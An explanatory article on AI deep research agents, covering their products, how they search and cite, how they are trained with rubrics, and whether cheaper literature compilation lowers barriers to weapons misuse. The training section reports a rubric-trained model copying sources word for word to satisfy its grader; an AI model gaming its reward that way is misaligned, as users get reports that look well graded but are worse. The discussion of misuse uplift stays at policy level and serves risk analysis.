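# Deep research agents and the cost of compiling technical literature for misuse

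## What is a deep research agent?

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches for sources over many steps, reads and combines what it finds, and returns a written report with citations. Google released one in December 2024 and OpenAI in February 2025. Exame's *Deep research para executivos* (2026), a Brazilian guide for managers, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity each had a dedicated deep research mode by November 2026, and that a report takes between a few minutes and half an hour. People use these systems to assess a market, catch up on a regulation, or review scientific and technical literature. The last use interests people who work on AI safety because compiling scattered technical papers used to take a trained person a lot of time, and some arguments for the safety of AI models assumed that it would.

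### From text prediction to research

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Without tools such as search, it answers from what it learned in training, so it has no access to a paper published last week. It can also produce a correctly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

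A tool call gets around part of this. The model writes a short piece of text in an agreed format, such as a web search request. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format, runs the search and pastes the results into the text that the model is continuing. An agent is a language model that uses such tools in a loop. It receives a goal, makes a call, uses the result to choose the next call, and continues until it stops with an answer, without needing anyone to approve each step.

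*Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Huawei and three British universities, defines a deep research agent as a system that plans as it goes, repeatedly uses tools to acquire and analyse outside information, and produces a comprehensive answer to an open-ended question. The definition does not require citations, but the main commercial products all supply them. Citations matter a lot for technical material, because a reader who cannot trace a claim to its source has to redo much of the work.

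An example shows what similar tools can't do. Suppose a town council wants to put nest boxes for swifts on a school, and an officer has to find out which designs the birds move into. The evidence is spread across ornithology journals, the newsletters of local bird groups, a consultant's PDF and perhaps a German thesis.

A search engine gives the user a ranked list of links. She still has to open them, discard most of them, and notice when two studies disagree.

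A chatbot with one search does a little more. It runs a query, reads a handful of pages and writes a few paragraphs. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the help page for the product, makes a similar distinction, recommending search for quick facts and deep research for depth. A single search finds only what its wording happens to match, so it misses the German thesis. Retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique, has much the same limit in its basic form, which follows a fixed order in which software fetches passages and the model then writes from them. Huang and colleagues treat this fixed order as the main contrast with deep research agents, whose second search can depend on what the first one found.

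To answer the question about swifts, the agent might split it into parts (box shape, height, direction, how long before birds arrive) and search on each. It might then find a page saying that recordings of swift calls draw birds to new boxes, which wasn't part of the question, and run a new search on that. After a few dozen searches, it would write up the results in sections, with links.

A deep research agent works from what other people have already written down. It may combine findings in a way that no single source does, but it cannot do fieldwork, such as putting up forty nest boxes and counting the birds. Systems that run experiments are different, although the boundary is not clear. In computer science, where an experiment is often just a program, The AI Scientist (August 2024) and Agent Laboratory (January 2025) write code, run it and write a paper about the outcome. Huang and colleagues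 list both among their deep research agents, which stretches the term rather far. OpenAI's deep research can also run code, but the examples in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) are simple arithmetic on published figures, such as working out Sweden's share of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics.

### The products, and what runs them now

The idea is older than the products. OpenAI's WebGPT, an experimental model from 2021, looked up information in a text-only browser, and STORM, a Stanford system from July 2024, searched for sources and wrote Wikipedia-style articles.

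Google's version came on 11 December 2024. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, announced it to paying users of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The user enters a question and approves or revises a research plan; Gemini then searches for a few minutes, starting new searches from what the earlier ones brought in, and produces a report with links to the original sources. Huang and colleagues put the model Gemini 2.0 Flash behind this product, but Citron told subscribers to pick "Gemini 1.5 Pro with Deep Research" from the menu, and his is the first-hand account. (Google announced 2.0 Flash on the same day, which probably explains the slip.)

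OpenAI's deep research followed on 2 February 2025, the date on OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), though some histories give the 3rd, when much of the press coverage appeared. OpenAI claimed that the agent does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. It ran on an early version of o3, optimised for browsing. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI promoted the agent for literature review from the first week. In *How educators are using deep research*, a newsletter for teachers, the company promised reports drawn from hundreds of online sources and repeated an admirer's verdict that the tool engaged with academic literature at close to the level of human scholarship. That verdict is advertising, but it shows that OpenAI saw literature review as one of the tool's uses.

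Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, and xAI released competing agents that same February; xAI called its agent Grok DeepSearch. Anthropic added a mode called Research to Claude later in 2025. The table in the survey by Huang and colleagues lists about fifty systems released between February 2024 and August 2025, including a dozen from March 2025 alone. Many come from academic groups or build on small models.

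Access widened just as fast. OpenAI at first offered deep research only to subscribers of its most expensive individual plan, ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *deep research のご紹介* (2025), the Japanese edition of the launch page, lists the later changes. From 24 April 2025, less than twelve weeks after the launch, Pro users had 250 queries a month, subscribers to the cheaper paid plans had 25, and free users had five. Pro cost $200 a month, so a subscriber who used all 250 queries paid 80 cents a report, although a lighter and cheaper version of the agent handled half of them.

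Deep research then began to merge into more general agents. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes as completing tasks on its own computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combines the research ability of deep research with the remote browser of an earlier agent called Operator, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. Such an agent could, for example, research three competitors and then make slides about them.

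Deep research has remained in the ChatGPT menu, but the newer ChatGPT agent is no longer available, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which directs readers to ChatGPT Work instead. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 as a general agent that can keep working on a project for hours. It launched on the model GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Always-on agents followed in the autumn. The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* compares Teammates with OpenAI's Dots, from September 2026, and Anthropic's Duet, from October. The sample jobs for a Teammate include legal research and running advertising campaigns.

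It is harder than it used to be to tell which model does the research in these products. In February 2026 OpenAI moved deep research to a model based on GPT-5.2. The same update let users restrict the search to chosen sites and interrupt a run. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reported that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version in ChatGPT, on 5 June 2026. The help page for deep research now refers only to "the latest models", with older ones as an option. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Sol as the current default for eligible users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and GPT-5.6 Luna for those on the Free and Go plans. It does not tie either model to deep research, so GPT-6 Sol is only a reasonable guess for a Plus or Pro subscriber's report. Perplexity chooses a mix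 of models for each query and does not let the user pick. Exame names the research modes in Gemini and Claude but not the models they use.

OpenAI has changed the system behind its "deep research" function several times without changing the name. A test score from February 2025 is for an early o3 with a browser, and by itself is little evidence of what the function does now.

The big companies are also not the only ones building these agents. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team, 2026) describes a search agent trained from a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model, which is small by current standards. The paper reports a score of 70% on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, and claims that the agent matches or beats leading closed products. These are the developers' own figures, and benchmark scores tend to overstate the ability of agents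 trained for them. But even if the agent is somewhat weaker than reported, the results suggest that a capable research agent no longer needs a very large model.

### Terms for talking about misuse

Most of what outsiders know about the risks of these products comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI published its system card for deep research on 25 February 2025, about three weeks after the first subscribers got the tool and while the company was preparing to give more people access.

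The concern in such documents is dual-use capability, which is useful both for legitimate work and for causing serious harm. A good summary of how a disease spreads helps people plan vaccination, but it could also help someone who wants to spread the disease. Because the same report serves both purposes, a developer cannot simply remove the harmful part.

Developers therefore try to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, chosen in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. One threshold in the deep research card concerns help to "novice actors" with known biological or chemical threats. A novice has no practical training in the field, but studies differ on how much basic education they allow, so a biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory counts as a novice in only some of them.

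Uplift is what a person can do with an AI system beyond what they could do without it, where the alternative is usually an ordinary search engine. A report full of alarming material gives no uplift to someone who would have found and understood it just as quickly without the system. Someone who would otherwise have given up may gain a lot, even from a dull report.

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and rarely write down. Someone who has hung two hundred nest boxes for swifts can tell from the street which gable will get too hot in July, but has probably never published anything about it. An agent that works from documents can't get this knowledge directly, so tacit knowledge comes up in nearly every argument about how much such agents could help a novice.

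The agents reduce the compilation cost, which is the time, skill and money needed to find, obtain, read, check and combine published sources on a technical question. The advertising doesn't make clear by how much. Google claims its agent saves hours, but a footnote to Citron's post explains that this figure compares the time a person would need to read everything the agent browsed with the time the agent needs to produce a report. A person doing a review would skip much of that material, and the comparison leaves out the time spent checking the report afterwards, so the real saving depends on how far a reader can trust the result. It could still be very large. A council fitting out a school would simply benefit. For technical knowledge that could do serious harm, the effect depends on whether the reading was ever what held people back, and on what they can do with a report once they have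 it.

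## Why was compiling technical literature thought to be a barrier to misuse?

Many published papers go unread, even though anyone may read them. Wilson (1977), writing about libraries in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, pointed out that a discovery from a hundred years ago can still count as part of what is known about the world, even if no one now alive has looked at the records that contain it. People who worry about misuse can take some comfort from this, because if dangerous knowledge is scattered across hundreds of papers, most of the people who might want it will never put it together.

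### Where the time goes

The council officer who wants nest boxes for swifts would have to do all five parts of compilation: finding the sources, getting access to them, reading them, judging which are right, and combining them.

Someone who wants to put up nest boxes for swifts on a school wall first has to find the relevant studies. A search for "nest boxes" may miss a paper about "artificial cavities" and will probably miss one about "Nistkästen". Then she needs access, and a journal may charge for each article, while a German thesis may exist only as a bound copy in a university library. To read them, she needs some German and enough statistics to follow the tables. If one study reports that swifts prefer boxes facing north and another finds no preference, she might have to notice that one team counted birds that looked into a box and the other counted birds that nested before she can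 judge between them. Finally, she has to combine results from different boxes and climates into advice for one wall.

Finding and getting access to technical papers mostly takes time and money, but reading and judging them also takes training. A beginner with unlimited time can still trust the wrong paper without noticing.

The best measurements of how much work it takes to compile literature come from systematic reviews, in which researchers set rules in advance for which studies to include, search for all of them, and document each choice. Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, examined 195 reviews of medical treatments. The average review had five authors and took 67 weeks from its registered start to publication. Searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records, and on average the reviewers kept fewer than 3% of them.

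Those 67 weeks are calendar time, including peer review and weeks when the authors were busy with other jobs. For hours worked, Bullers, Howard and colleagues cite a study by Allen and Olkin of meta-analyses, which pool the numerical results of many studies. The meta-analyses took a mean of 1,139 hours, including 588 spent searching, retrieving papers and building a database of them. Finding and obtaining papers therefore took about half the time, even for specialists. In environmental science, an average review took about 164 days of full-time work for one person, according to a summary from the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI). Checking the quality of the studies and extracting their details took at least as long as screening titles and abstracts.

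Researchers also underestimate how long a review takes. Bugajska, Hild and colleagues (2025), in *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, looked at reviews of animal studies. The reviews took a median of 11.5 months, compared with a planned median of 6.8. Only 51% of the 1,365 registered plans led to a published review, though some of the others may have been finished and never published.

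Skill makes a large difference, at least in searching. Medical librarians usually need many hours to build a search strategy, the set of terms and filters run in a database. *Evaluation of a new method for librarian-mediated literature searches for systematic reviews* compared one method of building a strategy with earlier time studies and found a median time of 60 minutes, down from 12.8 hours.

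For misuse by a trained reader, these figures are closer to an upper limit, because a systematic review has to be complete and defensible, while someone who only wants an answer that works can stop reading much earlier. The figures may be too low for an untrained reader, since every one of these studies timed professionals. The time needed was also falling before deep research agents existed. *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools* (Clark, Glasziou and colleagues, 2020) describes a team that did in two weeks what normally takes about a year.

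### Conclusions that nobody has drawn

Combining sources can also produce information that none of them contains. The information scientist Don Swanson gave the standard example in his 1986 paper *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Medical papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood tended to be thicker than normal and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped together more easily. Separate papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might treat Raynaud's. Swanson found no paper that had made the connection, because the people who studied the syndrome and the people who studied fish oil did not read or cite each other.

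The reasoning is simple once someone has both findings: fish oil changes a property of the blood, and that property is abnormal in the disease, so fish oil may help. The hard part is knowing which two literatures to combine. A library with 1,000 specialised literatures contains 499,500 possible pairs, nearly all of them useless, and no reader can try them all. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) describes Swanson's subject as literatures that are related in substance but not linked by their references. Someone who follows citations from paper to paper will therefore never get from one of these literatures to the other.

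Undiscovered public knowledge includes more than undrawn conclusions. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* also lists the hidden refutation, where a published result already contradicts or limits a hypothesis that people elsewhere still believe. This matters for anyone following technical instructions, because a method may look sound in the paper that introduced it but have a known flaw reported only in another field's journal.

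Swanson's conclusion was still a hypothesis, which doctors would have to test by giving patients fish oil. Even so, his example makes it hard to argue that a compilation is harmless whenever each of its sources is.

### Compilation in security policy

Governments had thought about this before Swanson. In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began paying three physicists to act as the weapons programme of an imaginary country. All three had just finished their PhDs, and none had worked on weapons. The Nth Country Experiment, as the laboratory called it, required them to produce a working design from unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work. According to a heavily redacted summary, the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

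Three person-years is very little labor for a government, so the experiment suggests that by the 1960s compiling a design was no real obstacle to a state that could hire a few physicists. The experiment did not measure how long the work would take people without a doctorate in physics, who might have needed thirty years or might never have succeeded. The laboratory had also asked only for a design on paper, and the three physicists built nothing.

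American secrecy rules deal with compilation directly. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a rule from an earlier presidential order that lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the separate items do not reveal. The relationship Swanson found in the fish oil literature was much like this. The Obama administration kept the principle when it replaced the order with *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Compilation* (2013), uses nearly the same wording in its rules for NASA.

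The rule has always had critics inside the classification system. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled nuclear secrets, told its staff the opposite, that a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, defends that older position. One of its arguments is that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, by definition, so releasing any number of them does no damage either. This assumes that the damage from a compilation is the sum of the damage from each item, but it isn't when two facts together imply a third.

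His better argument is that if a set of public facts reveals a secret, officials made a mistake when they released one of those facts. They should decide on each item as if every reader were an expert who already knew everything unclassified on the subject, which means assuming that compilation takes no effort. That assumption is sensible for a foreign intelligence service with a large staff, but very inaccurate for a lone amateur in 1992. Compiling the literature looked like a protection because the amateur would find it so much harder than the intelligence service would.

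Courts have struggled with the same problem. A newspaper reporter once asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under Army regulations, a single unit's rating was unclassified, and a district court ordered the release, noting that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1982, partly because it deferred to the Army's reading of its own rules. It is also hard to say how large a compilation must be before it should be secret. If the location of one missile silo is public and the locations of all 500 are secret, the right status for a list of 23, or even 499, is unclear.

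Another proposal was to classify a compilation because it would save an adversary a lot of work. The chapter mentions 15 person-years, a guideline from Manhattan Project decisions about releasing information, as a possible measure of "substantial effort". The Livermore physicists needed a fifth of that. The chapter rejects the proposal for lists that a clerk could assemble, such as a table of road distances. But a technical handbook or scientific review needs an expert, whose judgement about which information is reliable adds something that was not in the sources. Under the chapter's rule, officials could classify such a document if the added judgement was itself sensitive. A deep research report on a technical subject is an attempt at this expert kind of compilation.

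### The case that documents were never the obstacle

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that the focus on documents is misplaced because the binding constraints on biological weapons were tacit knowledge and organisation. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she notes that since the 1980s people have repeatedly predicted that a new technology would make biological weapons easy to build, and that past programmes mostly failed for other reasons.

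Her most striking evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff could not make it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the plant then took three more years of testing. Production took five years in all, and the result differed slightly from the original weapon.

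Stepnogorsk is about the closest historical case to a test of what happens when the literature has already been compiled. The staff didn't have to find the sources, pay for them or guess which were right, because the designers had written the documents and sent them. They still failed without the designers present, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good enough report would have been sufficient. However, this was production by a state, and someone with a much smaller aim might not face all the difficulties of running a plant.

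Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also explains why better writing would not have helped much. Some know-how belongs to one person, who may not realise that an experiment works because of a habit of theirs. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up. Some lies in how an organisation divides and manages its work. A programme must also fit its stages together, and what works at one stage can fail at the next. Secrecy makes this worse, because people who are hiding cannot easily share what they learn. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she finds the same constraints in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

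She concedes that people can write some tacit knowledge down. Scientists who work side by side put into words things that they had never thought to publish. An important disagreement is over how much tacit knowledge can be written down. If much of the know-how is missing from papers only because nobody bothered to include it, an agent that searches theses, forums and old manuals may recover some of it. Searching will not recover know-how that cannot be put into words.

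Reading the literature also takes training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a user without a background in the field can't tell whether AI-generated instructions are correct, and that experts who can would still have to test them in a laboratory. Her view overlaps here with the idea of compilation cost, because a novice who receives a finished report doesn't have to search for the material but may still lack the judgement to assess it.

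Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, puts more weight on the difficulty of searching. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* he contrasts typing a question and getting a combined answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Some users would not have found the information on their own, which early sceptics overlooked when they argued that a chatbot only repeated what a search engine could find.

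### If compilation becomes cheap

Suppose an agent can do all five parts of compilation well for the price of a subscription. If the work of compilation was the main barrier, novices should gain the most, because specialists already know their own literature. Novices with the agent should do clearly better than similar novices with a search engine, both in written plans and in practical work. Many more people could then attempt something harmful, because they could ask the agent instead of training as specialists. Specialists might also gain from the kind of connections Swanson found, to fields they don't read.

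If tacit knowledge was the main barrier, novices would get better plans but still fail at the bench. Only people who already had skills, equipment and colleagues would benefit, and even they would need to test and adapt what they had read. According to a George Mason University page (2024) on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work, new tools, including AI, also require new expertise. She would therefore prioritise export controls and inspections over regulating a new technology, because they disrupt a programme's attempts to build expertise and join its parts together.

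Perhaps neither barrier explains very much. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Those graduates can read the literature, and many have practical skills, so attacks must be rare mostly for another reason, presumably that hardly anyone wants to carry one out. Easier compilation could still matter in that case if it gave the capability to some of the few people who do want to, since so few people currently have both the capability and the desire.

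The compilation and tacit-knowledge accounts can both be partly right, because a project may need both the reading and the practical skill. The effect of making the reading easier then depends on the project's other steps. Under both accounts, an agent should improve a novice's written answers, so a high score on a written test can't distinguish between them. More useful evidence comes from observing novices do practical work, some with an AI system and some with only a search engine, as later laboratory trials did.

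## How does an agent turn a question into a cited report?

A deep research agent does all five parts of compilation, from finding sources to combining them, in a long series of small steps. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces these steps to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a short ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of the page at one address. The model keeps searching and fetching until it chooses to stop, then writes the report.

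The pages that the agent has collected form a pool of evidence D = {d₁, d₂, …, dₙ}, and the language model f uses them to answer the question q in a report r = f(q, D). Nothing in this set-up stops the model from filling gaps in D with what it remembers from training. Yu and colleagues therefore judge a report on whether D supports its claims, whether it reconciles sources that disagree, and whether it answers the whole question. A report that faithfully repeats a single paper can be well supported but leave much of the question unanswered.

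Working systems add some structure around the three actions. *Deep Research: A Survey of Autonomous Research Agents*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, divides the work into planning, developing queries, exploring the web and writing the report. Many agents also ask the user a question before they start.

### A question about printed titanium

Suppose an engineer wants to 3D-print a bracket in the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V and asks how much stress it can take for a million load cycles. Repeated loading can crack metal at a stress it would easily survive once, which engineers call fatigue. They measure it by loading similar samples at different stresses and counting the cycles until each breaks.

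The answers are scattered across many papers. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Fatigue database of additively manufactured alloys*, tried to collect all the fatigue data published on printed alloys up to the end of 2022. Their search returned 3,415 records. They downloaded 1,848 papers, 459 of which had data relating stress to the number of cycles. Ti-6Al-4V made up 90% of such data on printed titanium. An agent would probably read a few dozen of these papers, and its run might go as follows.

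The agent starts by clarifying the question, which is too vague to answer because fatigue life depends on the printing method, the surface finish, the heat treatment and the direction of the load. OpenAI's agent in ChatGPT asks clarifying questions, according to *Agents Go Deep*. The version sold to software developers doesn't, and OpenAI warns in its documentation that it "simply starts researching based on the input it receives", so a developer who wants a clarifying step has to build one. The engineer replies that she will use a laser printer and machine the surface smooth.

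Next the agent writes a plan. It might list separate searches for results on machined samples, the effect of heat treatment, the effect of printing direction, and ways to compare tests done under different loads. The agent can lose this plan because a model can work on only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a limit of 200,000 tokens, beyond which the system cut off text. A technical paper can easily take 10,000 tokens, so twenty could fill the window. Anthropic's agent therefore saves its plan in a separate memory before it searches.

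The agent then writes its search queries. "Fatigue" also means tiredness, so Zhang and Xu had to exclude papers about tiredness. 3D printing of metal has so many names that they searched for 28 terms and abbreviations, so an agent has the same trouble with synonyms as the council officer had with nest boxes. Anthropic found that its agents tended to start with long, specific queries that returned very little, so it now instructs them to start with short, broad queries and narrow down.

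The agent then has to choose which search results to open. Some agents open none and rely on the snippets, a practice Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. Others open the wrong pages. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its agent tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic PDFs, so the company added guidance on source quality.

Fetching can also fail. In one of the test sets Yu and colleagues used, websites that block automated readers stopped about 8% of an agent's steps. Huang and colleagues note that programming interfaces to search engines and databases are fast and cheap, but that an agent operating a browser as a person would can also read content that loads only when someone interacts with the page. Neither method gets past a journal's paywall. According to OpenAI, its agent could read only the open web and files the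 user uploaded at launch, but since February 2026 users can connect it to other sources.

Extracting the findings is harder for this question than for most. Fewer than 5% of the papers in Zhang and Xu's collection gave their fatigue data in tables. Nearly all the rest plotted them as points on a graph, so a fetch that returns only text would miss most of the numbers. OpenAI's agent can interpret images and PDFs, but a crowded graph is difficult. Zhang and Xu's software, which is older than today's models, recovered only 51% of the data points before people corrected its output. Zhang and Xu estimated that an expert could process four to eight papers an hour, so all 459 would take between 57 and 115 hours.

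For each result, the agent needs to record the stress, the number of cycles, the surface, the heat treatment and the source. It also needs the load ratio, which is the lowest stress in each cycle divided by the highest, because numbers from different papers aren't comparable without it. At this point the agent may have to revise its plan. Here are two invented results, both for samples that lasted a million cycles. Paper A reports a maximum stress of 600 megapascals (MPa) at a load ratio of 0.1, so the stress never fell below 60 MPa. Paper B reports 400 MPa at a ratio of −1, so the machine pushed as hard as it pulled.

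A's sample looks much stronger. But many papers report the amplitude, half the distance between the highest and lowest stress, instead of the maximum. The amplitude is 270 MPa for A and 400 for B, so on that measure B's sample looks stronger. That isn't a fair comparison either, because A's sample was also under a steady average pull of 330 MPa, and this kind of pull shortens a sample's life. An agent that notices the problem can search for a correction. *Predictive model to design for high cycle fatigue of stainless steels* quotes one that other researchers used for this titanium alloy:

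effective stress = maximum stress × (0.5 × (1 − load ratio))^0.28

This gives 480 MPa for A and leaves B at 400. A's sample is still stronger, but by 80 MPa instead of 200. An agent that copied 600 and 400 into a table would have cited both papers correctly but misled the engineer about the size of the difference.

The agent then has to decide when to stop searching, and no page it reads can confirm that it has found everything. Yu and colleagues saw some agents stop before they had enough evidence and others follow loosely related pages for many steps. Anthropic's early agents sometimes kept searching after they had enough. The company's instructions to its agents now include rough budgets, from three to ten tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten agents for a complex question.

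Finally, the agent writes the report and attaches citations. Zhang and Xu found that, across printed alloys, the fatigue strength at a million cycles ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 of the stress that breaks the metal in a single pull. A useful report would explain where in that range a machined bracket is likely to fall and why the studies differ. A single figure with a link would be easier to read but much less safe to rely on.

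Agents attach citations in different ways. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small open agent that cites as it writes, linking each claim to the snippet that supports it. Anthropic uses a separate citation agent, which searches the documents for a passage to support each claim in the finished report. This makes the writing simpler, but the citation agent could choose a passage that resembles the claim without supporting it. Citations also vary in precision. OpenAI says that its agent cites specific sentences or passages, whereas Shao and colleagues describe commercial products as typically linking only to a page. If the link is to a twenty-page paper with six graphs, the engineer still has to do most of the checking.

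### One agent, a fixed workflow or a team

Developers can organise these steps in several ways. OpenAI trained a single model to handle the whole run. The model learned in training when to search again and when to give up on a page, rather than following rules written by programmers. The project's leads defended this approach in a Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, which presents such training as probably a critical part of building the most powerful agents. The approach suits tasks like the titanium example, where the need for a correction formula became clear only halfway through. However, the training is expensive, and the model has to fit all its reading into one context window.

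A fixed workflow is cheaper to build. A programmer decides the order of the steps in advance (write five queries, fetch the top ten papers, pull out quotations, draft each section), and a general-purpose model carries out each one. Each step is easy to inspect when something goes wrong, but the workflow will have no step for a problem the programmer did not foresee, such as the one with load ratios. Ai2 ScholarQA, a literature tool that runs on a version of Claude, works this way. In tests by Shao and colleagues, it almost matched their own trained agent on questions about scientific literature but did much worse on health questions. They also noticed that fixed workflows tended to answer a simple factual question with a whole report.

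The researchers were testing their own agent in that comparison, and the systems ran on different models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the workflow. Another of their results is more favourable to fixed workflows. Adding a report-writing procedure to WebThinker, an open agent, raised its average score by 21 points. So a fixed procedure can greatly improve the reports of a model that never learned to write them, even if good training improves them more.

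Anthropic uses several agents at once. A lead agent writes the plan and starts other agents, usually three to five, each with its own instructions and context window. For the titanium question, one might look into surface finish, another into heat treatment and a third into printing direction. Each sends back a short summary, so the lead agent doesn't have to hold dozens of papers in its context window. Anthropic reports that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. On its internal test, a team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent using the lead agent's model.

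It isn't clear how much of that improvement came from dividing up the work. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. The company writes that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. A fairer comparison would give the single agent as many tokens as the team.

Teams also have trouble coordinating. Anthropic's subagents could not communicate with each other or receive corrections while they worked. When a lead agent briefly instructed subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated work on 2025 supply chains. A subtler version of this problem could occur with the titanium question. If heat treatment helps smooth samples more than rough ones, a subagent that looks only at heat treatment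 may combine the two, and the lead agent will receive only the average effect. Anthropic accepts that teams are a poor fit for tasks whose parts depend heavily on each other.

Current systems often mix these designs. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, finds that effective systems increasingly combine exploration, tools and a separate layer of checking.

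### How training teaches an agent to search

OpenAI trained its agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's system card, the company made new sets of browsing tasks for this training, from which the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and combine information from many websites.

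Some of the training tasks had known answers. For example, a task might ask what year a Japanese institute began publishing its data sheets on metal fatigue. The answer is 1978, so a grader only has to check whether the model gave that year, and nobody needs to show the model which queries to try. If the model abandons an unsuccessful line of search and then finds the right year, the training reinforces the change of approach along with the model's other steps. OpenAI says its agent learned to backtrack and react to new information through training of this general kind.

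A question such as how surface finish affects the life of printed titanium has no single right answer to check. For open-ended tasks OpenAI used rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain, and a reasoning model graded each answer against the list. OpenAI has not published the tasks or the rubrics, but Shao and colleagues released the code and data for a similar method. Each criterion in one of their rubrics has a weight, and a judge model gives the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. The score is

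S = (sum of weight × judgement over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose the rubric for the titanium question gives 3 points for stating the load ratio of each result, 2 for separating smooth samples from rough ones and 1 for covering heat treatment, and takes off 2 for giving a single figure without a range. A report states every load ratio, separates the surfaces only in places for half credit, ignores heat treatment and gives a single figure. Its score is (3 + 1 + 0 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33, and would have been about 0.67 if it had given a range.

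A model trained with rubrics learns to satisfy the grader, which isn't quite the same as writing a good report. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model that copies its sources word for word so that its citations always match. To address this, they kept changing the rubrics during training. Another model reviews several attempts at the same question, along with the pages those attempts found, and adds criteria that reward newly discovered facts or penalise tricks such as copying. The system keeps the criteria on which the attempts differ most, because the model learns nothing from a criterion that every attempt passes. Even so, a higher training score did not always mean a better score on separate tests.

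Rubrics also work better when they are specific and well informed. Shao and colleagues got better results from criteria based on an initial web search than from criteria that a model wrote from memory. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), rubrics that a trained model wrote for each question provided more useful rewards than general rubrics written by people. This kind of training needs many questions with reliable grading criteria, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) addresses the shortage of them.

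DR Tulu has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), even fewer than Huawei's SearchArt. The researchers trained it first on about 16,000 example runs by GPT-5 and then on about 9,000 questions with rubrics. In a shorter experiment, they used the small open model they had started from, instead of OpenAI's models, to write the rubrics and do the judging, and lost only 1.3 points. They put the cost of a query at about a fifth of a cent, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's agent on the same literature questions.

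### Why persistence pays

Training and architecture both affect how long an agent keeps looking, and a little arithmetic shows why that matters so much. Suppose that an answer needs k separate facts, and that each query aimed at a fact finds it with probability p. A single query misses with probability 1 − p. All of n queries miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To get the chance of finding all k facts, multiply this by itself k times:

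(1 − (1 − p)^n)^k

With p = 0.2 and five facts, the results are:

| Queries for each fact | Queries in total | Chance of finding one given fact | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 25 | 67% | 14% |
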